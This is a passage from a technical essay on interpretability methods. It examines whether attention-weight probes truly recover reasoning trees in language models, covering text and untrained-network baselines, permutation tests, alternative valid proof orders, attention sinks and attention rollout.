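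A stronger text baseline can change the conclusion again. Clark and colleagues also looked for heads that connect a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one, such as "she" to "the doctor". The best head was right 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A set of four hand-written rules, which also checked number and gender, reached 69%. The head did worse than these rules, but it would have looked far more impressive if the study had compared it only with choosing the nearest mention.

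### The case with two statements

On one-step ProofWriter problems with only two statements, Hou and colleagues found that the untrained network did as well as the trained ones. Both statements are useful in these problems, so the probe only has to identify which has height 0 and which has height 1. Their appendix lists a macro-F1 of 100% for few-shot LLaMA, finetuned LLaMA and the untrained network.

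The normalised score is then

$$S = \frac{100 - 100}{100 - 100} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. The main table nevertheless prints 100 for both trained versions, probably copied from the raw figures. A reader would take this as a perfect result, although the trained model had no advantage at all. The table leaves the selection score blank for two statements because the answer is trivial, and the height score should have been blank too.

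The untrained network's high score with two statements is odd. With four, its macro-F1 for heights was 47.4%, and it stayed between 44% and 55% for inputs of up to 24 statements, which is about what guessing would give. If untrained attention weights revealed the length or order of two statements, they should reveal at least some of this with four. Repeated problems could explain the difference. Very short problems have few possible wordings, and a given network always produces the same weights for the same text, so the nearest-neighbour classifier might have found stored copies of the test problems. The published figures are not enough to confirm this without a search for duplicates.

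For selection, the untrained network was also above chance on short inputs. Guessing each label as often as it occurs gives a macro-F1 of about 50%. The untrained network reached 62.4% with four statements and 63.3% with eight, compared with 79.2% and 73.4% for few-shot LLaMA. With eight statements, the untrained network therefore achieved more than half of LLaMA's lead over guessing. The normalised score does remove this part, because it corrects for the random-model baseline.

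### Testing against many untrained networks

With 24 statements, few-shot LLaMA's macro-F1 for selection was 4.9 points higher than the untrained network's. But that baseline comes from a single network, and another draw of random weights would give a different score. We can't tell whether 4.9 points is a lot without knowing how much scores vary across untrained networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a proper statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper warns that methods for interpreting neural networks can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain.

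For the test, one runs the complete method on $B$ networks with random weights and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on random network $b$. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. MechanisticProbe uses one untrained network, which gives a minimum of 0.5, so its result could never be significant by this test. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. The language model doesn't have to be retrained, but the test requires running each random network on the same texts and refitting the probe.

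The paper tried this with 100 random networks on three tasks, all with probes that read vectors from the residual stream:

- Linear probes on BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance in every layer. In no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.
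- For the coordinates of places, the random networks kept their trained word vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to 38%. By the final layers, the trained network was clearly better than the random ones.

An even stronger case comes from *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026), which studied a network that designs molecules step by step. The network's internal vectors predicted properties such as size, polarity and similarity to known drugs very well. An untrained network of the same design did practically as well on all of them, with a difference of only 0.005 for similarity to drugs. The network receives a description of every atom, and its design passes most of this information on to the probe even without training. A S and colleagues therefore do not treat the high probe scores as evidence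 of learned chemistry.

Untrained networks were hard to beat in these cases but easy to beat for BERT's attention. This is probably because a residual stream vector contains the input word or atom from the start, and a probe can still recover much of it after random layers. An untrained attention weight is a single number with little connection to the word. Probes of attention weights therefore need a text baseline even more than probes of vectors do, because the untrained network will often score near chance even when the text alone is enough to predict the answer.

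### Position, text and training in one comparison

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) reports all these baselines for the same data. The researchers recorded Qwen3-32B as it handled customer requests in a simulated shop by calling software tools, such as one that looks up a customer and another that looks up an order. They drew an edge from one call to a later one if part of the first call's output reappeared in the later call's input. They then trained a linear probe to predict these edges from the residual stream.

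Their data had 1,129 pairs of calls, of which 286 had an edge. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a pair with an edge above a pair without one, so chance is 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained network, shuffled labels (average of 500 runs) | 0.491 |
| Untrained network and position | 0.738 |
| Position only | 0.792 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
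| Trained network | 0.869 |

The trained network's score is 0.38 above shuffled labels, 0.13 above the untrained network, 0.08 above position and 0.04 above the richest text baseline. All four differences are real, but someone who saw only the first would greatly overestimate what the probe had found. Adding the untrained network's features to position lowered the score, presumably because the classifier overfit to thousands of meaningless numbers.

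The position baseline is five numbers: the places of the two calls in the sequence, the distance between them, the total number of calls and the relative place of the later one. Sun and Kazakov measured what the network adds by giving one classifier these five numbers and another the same numbers plus the network's vectors. The gain was 0.0775, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.127. This design is better than comparing two separate scores because the gain includes only what position can't provide.

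Overlapping text is a particular concern in this study because it also defines the edges. Sun and Kazakov therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter definition, which requires the same value in fields of the same type and ignores accidental letter matches. The gain over position rose to 0.289, which suggests accidental matches had not inflated the original result.

They also looked at indirect dependencies, in which one call feeds another through calls in between. On one benchmark, position alone scored 0.805 and the network's vectors added 0.161. On another, position scored 0.872 and the vectors added 0.060. On a third, where the model writes its whole plan at once, position scored 0.891 and the vectors added nothing. The model may still have represented the structure on the third benchmark, but when the order of the calls is almost enough to predict the answer, we can't tell from the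 data whether the model represents anything more.

### What text baselines can still miss

Zhong and colleagues compared their probes of reasoning graphs with versions that used single statements, word counts or shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels reduced the scores to about chance, but the single-statement version kept a weak signal. That makes sense if the wording of a statement hints at its depth, as it does for facts and rules. This weak signal stayed roughly flat across layers, while the full version's score peaked in the middle layers. The full probe's score therefore evidently depends on the rest of the problem, not only on the form of the statement.

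But none of these baselines is an untrained network that reads the whole problem, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the network's design rather than its training. There is also no positional baseline. The model rereads each statement after the full problem, which puts all statements in a similar place, but it can still attend to where the statement first appeared, and that position separates facts from rules in the printed problem.

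One can also nearly infer the edges from depth. In the test data, 90% of the pairs that are one level apart have an edge between them, compared with 11% of those two levels apart and even fewer of those farther apart. A rule that draws an edge between every pair one level apart would reach an $F_1$ of about 0.86 on the pairs in Zhong and colleagues' count. This rule needs the true depths, so it isn't a text baseline. But a probe that had found only the depths would get most of the edges too, so good scores for depth and for edges are not two independent pieces of evidence.

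### Which baseline answers which question

The baselines are not interchangeable, because each removes something different.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Position only | Is the order of the statements enough? |
| Length, form and shared words | Is the surface of the text enough? |
| Fully untrained network | Are the text and the network's design enough without any learning? |
| Trained word vectors with random layers | Do the trained layers add anything to the words? |
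| Shuffled labels | Can the probe fit labels unrelated to the reasoning? |
| Trained network that can't do the task | Are habits from general training enough? |

Comparing a trained model with an untrained network can't rule out that the probe's score comes from something the model learned other than reasoning. Training on ordinary text teaches a model to attend to recent words, repeated words, names and words such as "if". All of these attention patterns can help a probe find useful statements or separate facts from rules, and an untrained network has none of them.

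A trained network that fails at the task is a better comparison, since it shares many of these habits. In the number task, GPT-2 as released serves as this comparison. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) also compares trained networks of equal depth, along with using shuffled labels and an untrained network. LLaMA on ProofWriter has no such comparison. The few-shot and finetuned versions can both do the task, and Hou and colleagues did not probe LLaMA without examples in the prompt, when it answered at chance level.

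That version would be a useful control and easy to run. It should be combined with a text baseline like Sun and Kazakov's. One classifier would receive each statement's position, length, form and number of words shared with the question, and another would receive the same features plus the attention weights. For the heights in one-step proofs, the first classifier would probably score close to 100%, so adding attention weights could hardly improve the score.

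Longer proofs are harder to reconstruct from word overlap with the question, but two-step proofs may still be too short to prevent it. In the Erin example, the question is whether Erin is white. Statement A contains "Erin", statement C contains "white", and statement B ("If someone is cold then they are rough") contains neither, so a classifier that knows only which words each statement shares with the question can put all three in the right order. Suppose the chain had three rules instead, from cold to rough, from rough to round and from round to white. The first two rules would have the same form, nearly the same length and no adjective in common with the question. If the statements were also in random order, a classifier could order those two rules only by following the links between them.

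## How can a probe miss a procedure that the model does follow?

Baselines and control tasks guard against false agreement but not against false disagreement, in which the probe misses a valid tree that the model follows. This can happen when the probe discards the attention weights that would reveal the procedure, or when the reference tree is only one of several correct ones.

### What averaging, pooling and the last token leave out

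*A Implies B* shows that a model's reasoning can depend mostly on a few heads. It examines how Google's Gemma-2-9B solves short logic problems, each containing two rules, such as "A or B implies C", and three facts, such as "A is true". When the researchers let only 13 heads respond to the question and froze all the others, the model kept about 94% of its usual preference for the right answer. One of these heads, in layer 19, puts an average of more than 85% of its attention weight on a single token, the conclusion of the rule the question is about.

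Gemma-2-9B has 16 heads per layer. If one head in layer 19 specialised in finding rules and gave a token about 80% of its attention, while the other 15 gave it 1% each, the average would be about 6%. The average would also be 6% if no head specialised in finding rules and all 16 gave the token 6%. A probe that receives only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

A study of syntax suggests how large the loss from averaging attention heads can be. Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, extracted trees from BERT's attention for 1,000 English sentences. The trees contained 46.4% of the correct links when all heads in a layer were averaged, and 62.0% when heads were selected for each grammatical relation. The selection used annotated sentences, so not all of the gap is due to averaging.

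A probe that reads only the last token misses steps that happen at earlier tokens. In Gemma, the head that finds the rule acts at the position of the variable in the question, a few tokens before the model has to answer. At the last position, another head gives about half of its attention weight (leaving out the solved examples in the prompt) to that variable and collects the information about the rule from there. Someone who looked only at this second head would conclude that the model attends to the question and not to the rule.

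For LLaMA, MechanisticProbe takes the largest attention weight from any token of the question, so it could still detect a head that finds rules from those tokens, but it can't detect work done at the positions of the statements. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a lot of such work in four models. Its problems give a few facts, such as "A is True", then define C by a logical expression in A and B, and ask for C. The researchers ran each problem alongside a copy in which one changed fact reversed the answer. They then copied the vector at one position from the original run into the altered run and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original.

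The position that mattered most was the truth value of the changed fact in the early layers, the last token of the expression in the middle layers, and the last token of the question in the late layers. Some heads, which Chen and colleagues call transmission heads, gather information within the facts or the expression and carry it to the end of that part. Replacing the outputs of 64 such heads in Qwen3-14B with average values lowered the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.72 on the probability scale. Doing the same to 64 heads without an identified role raised the lead by 0.04. The separation was much less clear in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so the evidence for distinct roles comes mainly from Qwen3.

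MechanisticProbe discards the weights that transmission heads use, and pooling loses detail in the rest. By the middle layers, the token at the end of the expression also carries information about the facts, but the probe would count any later attention to that token as attention to the expression alone.

Chen and colleagues also found that the truth values of the facts still mattered in late layers, and mattered more in harder problems (difficulty and this effect had an average correlation of 0.45). A probe that reads from the end of the text may therefore find the facts more easily in harder problems than in those where the model has already passed on their content.

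### Perfect answers and a score of 17

Finetuned LLaMA is a good test case for these losses because, with 24 statements, it answered every ProofWriter question correctly but had a selection score of only 17.

Part of the problem is the measure, macro-F1. A classifier that always recognises 80% of the useful statements and wrongly picks 10% of the useless ones has a macro-F1 of 85% when two of four statements are useful. When two of 24 are useful, its macro-F1 is 75%, because it makes 2.2 wrong picks per question instead of 0.2. The attention weights separate the statements equally well in both cases. Finetuned LLaMA's macro-F1 fell much further, from 80.5% with four statements to 57.3% with 24, so this effect is probably not the whole explanation. To compare inputs of different lengths, one could instead report how often a useful statement ranks above a useless one, which doesn't depend on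 their proportions.

LLaMA may also have learned a shortcut that lets it answer without finding the useful statements. The finetuned model was right on every question of depth 2 and 3 as well, which rules out shortcuts that work only for one-step proofs, but artificial data can still contain subtler regularities. To test for a shortcut, one could change a useful statement so that the right answer changes but the text looks much the same. For example, one could replace "If someone is cold then they are green" with "If someone is big then they are green". If nothing else in the text makes Fiona green or big, it no longer follows that Fiona is green. A model that relies on "Fiona" and "green" appearing in the text would give the same answer as before. Hou and colleagues edited statements for few-shot LLaMA, but only useless ones, to test how well the model handled noise.

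Another possibility is that LLaMA does find the statements through attention but the probe loses the evidence. Hou and colleagues dropped 18 layers and averaged over 32 heads, which left the probe with 14 numbers for each statement. One could rerun the probe with heads and tokens kept separate. If it scored much higher on new problems, and scores on the control tasks did not rise just as much, that would show that the simplification had hidden the selection. The control comparison is needed because a larger input also makes memorising easier.

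Irrelevant wording details may also obscure the pattern. Jian and Reddy replaced single words in a sentence with others of the same kind and averaged the attention over the resulting versions. With ten replacements for each word, the share of correct links rose from 44.3% to 46.4%. For verbs separated from their subject by a clause, as in "the pilot that the minister likes cooks", the share of correct subject–verb links rose from 71.1% to 79.5%. Renaming Fiona and exchanging the adjectives throughout a ProofWriter problem would leave the reasoning tree unchanged, so one could average the weights over many such versions to remove some of the noise.

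A more direct check is to test the probe on a model that has certainly learned the structure. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* did this for syntax by training a multilingual BERT to parse sentences in 18 languages and then extracting trees from its attention for the same sentences. In English, the best head's share of correct links rose from 47% to 71%. In Chinese it fell from 42% to 38%, below the 41% achieved by linking neighbouring words. If the trained parser handles Chinese well, the trees extracted from its attention miss a structure that it uses. For reasoning, one could train LLaMA to name the useful statements as well as answer the question. If it named them all correctly and the selection score stayed at 17, the low score would not mean that the model had failed to find them.

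The selection may also happen outside the attention from the question. The question comes after the statements, so the causal mask prevents the vectors at the statements' positions from depending on it. LLaMA therefore can't select statements at those positions by their relevance to the question, but it could combine facts with matching rules in advance. If "Fiona is cold" comes before "If someone is cold then they are green", the vector at the end of the rule could already encode that Fiona is green. The question would then only need to attend to the rule, and the probe would miss the fact. Alternatively, the question could attend to many statements about equally, and the feed-forward networks could filter out the irrelevant information.

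*A Implies B* has evidence on both points. Gemma and Mistral did little of the work before the question, whereas three-layer transformers trained only on the task already had part of the answer in their second layer. Finetuned LLaMA is a large pretrained model with a lot of training on one task, so it might resemble either group. In Gemma, only the first layer's feed-forward network had much influence. Chen and colleagues found that disabling feed-forward networks affects the answer, but they did not determine what these networks compute.

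*A Implies B* also describes a test that could settle whether attention selects the rule. The researchers swapped the two rules in the text, which doesn't change the answer, and copied only the keys at the rules' positions from the swapped text into the original run. This makes a head that locates the right rule attend to the wrong one instead, and the model's preference shifts away from the right answer. In Gemma, the heads that locate the rule showed the largest effects. If the test had the same result in finetuned LLaMA, its attention would be selecting the rule, and the low score would be due to a flaw in the probe.

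### A valid order that counts as wrong

Even a probe that lost no information could disagree with the reference tree, because the model may not follow the annotated proof. In the example of Erin, the model could instead merge the two rules before applying them to her.

| Statement | Height in the annotated order (A, B, C) | Height if the rules come first (B, C, A) |
|---|---|---|
| A: Erin is cold | 0 | 2 |
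| B: cold people are rough | 1 | 0 |
| C: rough people are white | 2 | 1 |

A model that merges the rules first gets none of the three heights right against the annotated order, although its reasoning is valid. Assigning the heights at random would get one right on average. Accepting both orders fixes this but makes guessing easier. There are six ways to assign three different heights, so the chance that a random assignment matches exactly rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Its expected number of correct heights, counted against whichever order fits better, rises from 1 to 1.5.

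These figures assume a probe that reads the order directly, for instance from the layer where each statement first stands out. MechanisticProbe instead learns from labelled examples. If a model always merged B and C first, its attention to the three statements would still differ in a regular way, and the classifier could learn to match those patterns to the annotated heights. Its output would then agree perfectly with an order that the model never used. False disagreement would arise mainly if the model changed its order between problems, so that the same height went with different attention patterns.

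Hou and colleagues avoided these complications by leaving out the deeper ProofWriter questions and those with several annotated proofs. Two thirds of the remaining test questions need only one statement, and the rest need a single inference. The ProofWriter results therefore can't show how LLaMA orders two or more rules, although the few-shot model answered about 75% of the questions of depth 2 and 3 correctly. The researchers kept ARC questions of depth 2. If some of those also allow several orders, false disagreement could explain part of the low height score there (53).

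Even at depth 1, some ambiguity remains, because a model can start from the fact or from the rule. In Gemma-2-9B, the head that finds the rule is in layer 19 and the one that processes the facts is in layer 26. Hou and colleagues' results for LLaMA suggest the opposite order, with the fact standing out in layer 2 and the rule only later. The models and problems differ, so both findings may be correct.

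### Procedures that differ from the annotated one

Theory and experiments with small transformers suggest that such alternatives are common. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the task of finding the path from the root of a tree to a given goal. Climbing from the goal always leads to the root because each node has only one parent, but going down from the root can lead to a dead end because a node can have several children. They prove that training can teach a one-layer transformer to write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. One head finds the next node, and another switches the direction once the path reaches the root.

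If the reference tree ran from the root to the goal, a probe applied to the first half of this output would find every edge but reverse its direction. The training examples contained both halves, so the proof doesn't establish whether a model would take this route without seeing it in training. The small transformer in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* climbs the tree from the goal internally, without writing the reverse path.

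A model can also carry out several steps at once. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, analysed transformers that receive a list of links, such as 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5, followed by a starting number. The model has to follow the links from that number. With three layers and a start at 1, it can reach 5 as follows:

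1. In the first layer, the two halves of each link come together at one position.
2. In the second layer, the last position picks up 1→2. At the same time, the position of 3→4 picks up 2→3 and 4→5, if both come earlier in the text.
3. In the third layer, the last position finds the merged stretch from 2 to 5 and reaches the answer.

The links in the middle merge before the starting number is connected to them, just as rules B and C can merge before the model applies them to Erin. A reference chain with heights 0, 1, 2 and 3 does not describe this procedure. Under Tian and colleagues' rules for how information can spread, the largest number of steps $S$ that a transformer with $L$ layers can complete in one pass satisfies

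$$2^{L-1}-1 \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

and the exact value depends on the order of the links in the text. For three layers the limits are 3 and 4, and for four layers they are 7 and 13. Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to test this. It solved three-step problems perfectly and 46.1% of four-step problems. When the third link came after the second and the fourth, its accuracy on four steps was about 90%, and otherwise it was about 20%.

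The order of the statements can therefore determine which procedure a model can use, and whether it can solve the problem at all. This makes the recommended control for position, shuffling the statements, harder to interpret. If the probe's score drops after shuffling, the probe may have relied on position, or the model may have had to use a different procedure. Checking whether the model's accuracy also drops helps, but it would not reveal a switch between two procedures that both work.

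*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a similar procedure for tracking a series of rearrangements, such as swaps of cups on a table. The model first combines neighbouring rearrangements, so that $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ becomes $(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. Each position then summarises a growing stretch of the sequence before the model uses the starting arrangement.

Some procedures weigh several possible trees instead of choosing one. "I saw him with the binoculars" has two trees, depending on who has the binoculars. The inside-outside algorithm is a standard way to weigh them. Its inside pass calculates, for every stretch of a sentence, how likely each grammatical category is to produce exactly those words. Its outside pass uses the rest of the sentence to correct these estimates. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*,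 Parley (2026) trained small transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels and 1,872 possible tree shapes.

When all the training sentences had the same tree shape, a three-layer transformer worked through the grammar one level per layer. When the shapes varied, the most abstract category became readable around the middle of transformers with 6 or 12 layers, and the second half of the layers gradually improved the prediction. We would expect this division if the network ran the inside-outside algorithm, but Parley's evidence comes from probing hidden states and not from interventions, so the network could be running a different algorithm with the same division.

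These results weaken the idea that layers correspond to heights in the tree, which Hou and colleagues used to interpret their results by layer. The correspondence held in the network that was always given the same tree shape but disappeared in networks given many shapes. The results also suggest a limit of decoders that must return exactly one tree. If a model represented several possible proofs until late in its computation, such a decoder would report at most one of them.

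### When the annotation scheme changes the score

Research on syntax shows how much a score can depend on the reference trees. Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) are two schemes for annotating sentences, and linguists have reasons for both. The schemes treat words such as "from" differently. In "chased the cat from the room", UD links "chased" directly to "room", while SUD links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

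In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of probe on each scheme for 13 languages. The probe read trees from BERT's hidden states, and it scored 3 to 4 percentage points higher for UD on average, and more than 10 points higher for Italian and Japanese. In Basque and Turkish, some layers fitted SUD better. An ordinary parser did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so SUD isn't simply harder to learn. However, SUD trees are taller (5.9 against 4.2 on average), and UD's advantage was larger in languages where the two schemes' trees differ more in shape.

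Jian and Reddy found the opposite preference. The trees they extracted from BERT's attention contained 46.4% of the correct links under UD and 59.0% under SUD. Both scores are for the same trees, so the 12.6-point difference comes entirely from the choice of reference. Some of it may arise because SUD links in English are slightly shorter and therefore easier to guess from position. Jian and Reddy suggest that their untrained method and Kulmizev and colleagues' trained probe may recover different kinds of linguistic information.

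For reasoning trees, the equivalent choice is whether a proof may merge two rules and whether it starts from the facts or the question. Researchers usually take this choice from a dataset whose creators had other purposes in mind.

### Scoring against a set of trees

The natural remedy is to compare the probe's tree $\hat T$ with every tree in a set $R$ of valid ones and keep the best score:

$$S = \max_{T \in R} s(\hat T, T)$$

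Here $s$ can be any of the usual measures, such as the share of correct edges. Researchers should fix the set before they run the probe, by working out from the logic of each problem which combinations are valid. If they add a tree because the probe returned it and it looks reasonable, almost any output can count as correct. ProofWriter's own list of proofs isn't enough, because those proofs never merge two rules.

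If the trained model's tree may match any member of $R$, the trees from untrained networks, shuffled labels and positional rules must be allowed to do so too. How much this raises the chance score depends on the length of the argument. In a chain such as the one about Erin, any two neighbouring links can combine, but A and C can't combine directly because they share no term. If a tree records only which statements or conclusions combine, and not the order of steps that could happen at the same time, the number of valid trees is as follows.

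| Statements in the chain | Possible trees | Valid trees | Chance that a random tree is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 5 | 105 | 14 | 13% |
| 6 | 945 | 42 | 4% |

A match with the set of correct trees is very little evidence against guessing when there are three statements, but strong evidence when there are six, even though 42 trees then count as correct. The longer ProofWriter questions that Hou and colleagues left out would therefore be the most informative for this kind of scoring.

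The result also depends on whether the researcher picks the best tree for each problem or one procedure for all of them. In the Erin example, a probe that assigns heights at random matches the annotated order in 17% of problems, or 33% if it may match either order in each problem. If the researcher instead chooses the one order that fits better across 100 problems, the figure is only about 19%, and choosing on half of the problems and scoring on the other half removes that small advantage. A single procedure is also a more definite claim about the model. But it would fail for a model that adapts its procedure to the order of the text, as Tian and colleagues' transformer must, unless the procedure specifies which steps to use for each order.

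For a model that weighs several trees at once, the probe should return a probability for each tree instead of a single choice. Its score can then be the total probability it gives to the valid trees. If a probe gives 0.4 to each of the two valid trees for Erin and 0.2 to the invalid one, it scores 0.8 when both valid trees count and 0.4 when only the annotated tree counts. Spreading the probability evenly over all three trees would already score 0.67 by the first measure, so 0.8 is a modest result.

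## Do attention weights show where information goes?

Averaging attention weights over heads and pooling them over tokens discard some of the detail in the weights. But even the full set of weights only partly shows information flow, which is how the content at one position changes later states and the output. The size of a position's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight, and the content of that contribution depends on what earlier layers have already added at that position.

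### Large weights on short vectors

After a head has added up its weighted value vectors, an output matrix converts the sum into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, merge these steps, so that each position $j$ has one transformed vector $f(x_j)$ and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

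Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the output matrix. Position $j$ contributes a vector of length $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a rule with $\lVert f(x_j)\rVert = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.1 to a fact with $\lVert f(x_j)\rVert = 5$. The rule contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the fact one of length 0.5. A probe that reads the weights would rank the rule above the fact, although the fact adds a vector more than five times as long to the residual stream.

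Differences this extreme are probably rare. In BERT, the standard deviation of the vector lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean, and in the most variable head the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. The vector for the marker that BERT places between two texts tended to be short where its weight was large (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

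Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), but how common a word is hardly affects its attention weight. In the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough", a probe that averages plain weights counts attention to "then" as much as attention to "rough". If LLaMA resembles BERT here, attention to "then" adds much less to the residual stream than attention to "rough" does.

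Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether contributions match a known structure better than weights do. They trained models to translate German into English, linked each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution, and compared the links with alignments drawn by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Both tests used the same models and the same rule for choosing links, so some of the mismatch with the human alignments came from reading weights alone.

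The same formula shows another problem with averaging weights over heads. A layer adds the heads' vectors, so two heads that both give a token a weight of 0.5 can contribute opposite vectors that cancel, even though the average weight is still 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the contributions of all heads first and then measure the length of the sum.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the weight almost regardless of what the text says. In BERT they are mostly separator markers and punctuation. In models with a causal mask, the usual sink is the first token, which every later position can attend to. A head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's heads use the separator for this purpose, because changing the weights on it had little effect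 on the model's predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found explain how this can work, since even a large share of a vector close to zero adds little to the head's output.

An attention sink distorts a tree probe even when the sink lies outside the statements. Suppose the sink receives 0.8 of the attention weight in one problem and 0.4 in another, and a useful statement receives half of the remainder each time. The statement's weight is then 0.10 in the first problem and 0.30 in the second, although its weight relative to the other statements is the same.

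Deleting the sink and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 would remove this difference but create a new one. If an idle head puts 0.99 on the sink and 0.006 and 0.004 on two statements, rescaling turns the two smaller weights into 0.6 and 0.4, making the head appear to read both statements. Measuring contributions avoids having to choose whether to delete the sink, since the sink's contribution is already small and the idle head's other contributions stay small.

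### Different weights, same output

Different attention weights can give the same head output. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional value vectors 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 1, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first set puts most of the weight on the outer two tokens and the second puts most of it on the middle one, but the rest of the network receives the same output from the head either way.

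*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens in any head whose input is long enough. If the text has $n$ tokens and the head's value vectors have $d$ dimensions, the weights at each position can vary in at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions without changing the output. Heads in BERT and GPT-2 have 64 dimensions, so the result doesn't apply to Hou and colleagues' number task, which has only 16 tokens. LLaMA's heads have 128 dimensions, but a ProofWriter problem with 24 statements, preceded by four solved examples, has far more tokens than that.

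This means that some differences between two attention patterns don't affect the head's output, but a trained probe can still learn from them. LLaMA's queries and keys still determine a single set of weights for each problem. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights exactly for texts shorter than 64 tokens and resembled them less as texts grew longer. The raw weights peaked on the separator token in the middle layers, and this peak disappeared in effective attention.

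### What a position contains in later layers

Tree probes label each position by its original token, but by the later layers the vector there also contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT with gradients, which show how strongly a small change in each input token would change a given vector. After the first layer, the token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total contribution to its vector. The median fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

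Even so, a linear map followed by a nearest-neighbor search could identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. A position's vector usually identifies its token, even though most of what influences the vector comes from other positions. It is therefore reasonable to keep labeling a position with its word, such as "rough", but not to assume that a head attending to it gets information only from that word.

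This makes the edges of a reasoning tree ambiguous. A rule's later vectors may already contain the conclusion that follows from the rule and an earlier fact, so an attention weight from the question to the rule could mean that the model uses the rule alone or that it uses that conclusion.

### Following the weights through the layers

Attention rollout tries to solve this by tracing the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat each weight as the proportion of content that passes from one position to another. To allow for the residual stream, they assume that half of each new vector comes from the vector already at that position:

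$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

$A^{(l)}$ is the table of weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that multiplying the tables is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to a final position, then adding the products.

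Suppose that in layer 1 a rule's position gives 0.8 of its weight to a fact, and that in layer 2 the question gives 0.9 of its weight to the rule and none to the fact. Each position keeps its remaining weight on itself. After halving, the path from the question through the rule to the fact has a weight of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. The rule gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the question keeps 0.55. Rollout therefore links the question to the fact, although the raw weight between them in layer 2 is zero.

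Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. In the first layer, raw attention reached 0.69, as we would expect if mixing causes the problem. Rollout had almost no advantage in a smaller version of BERT finetuned to classify film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

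### Why the first token takes over

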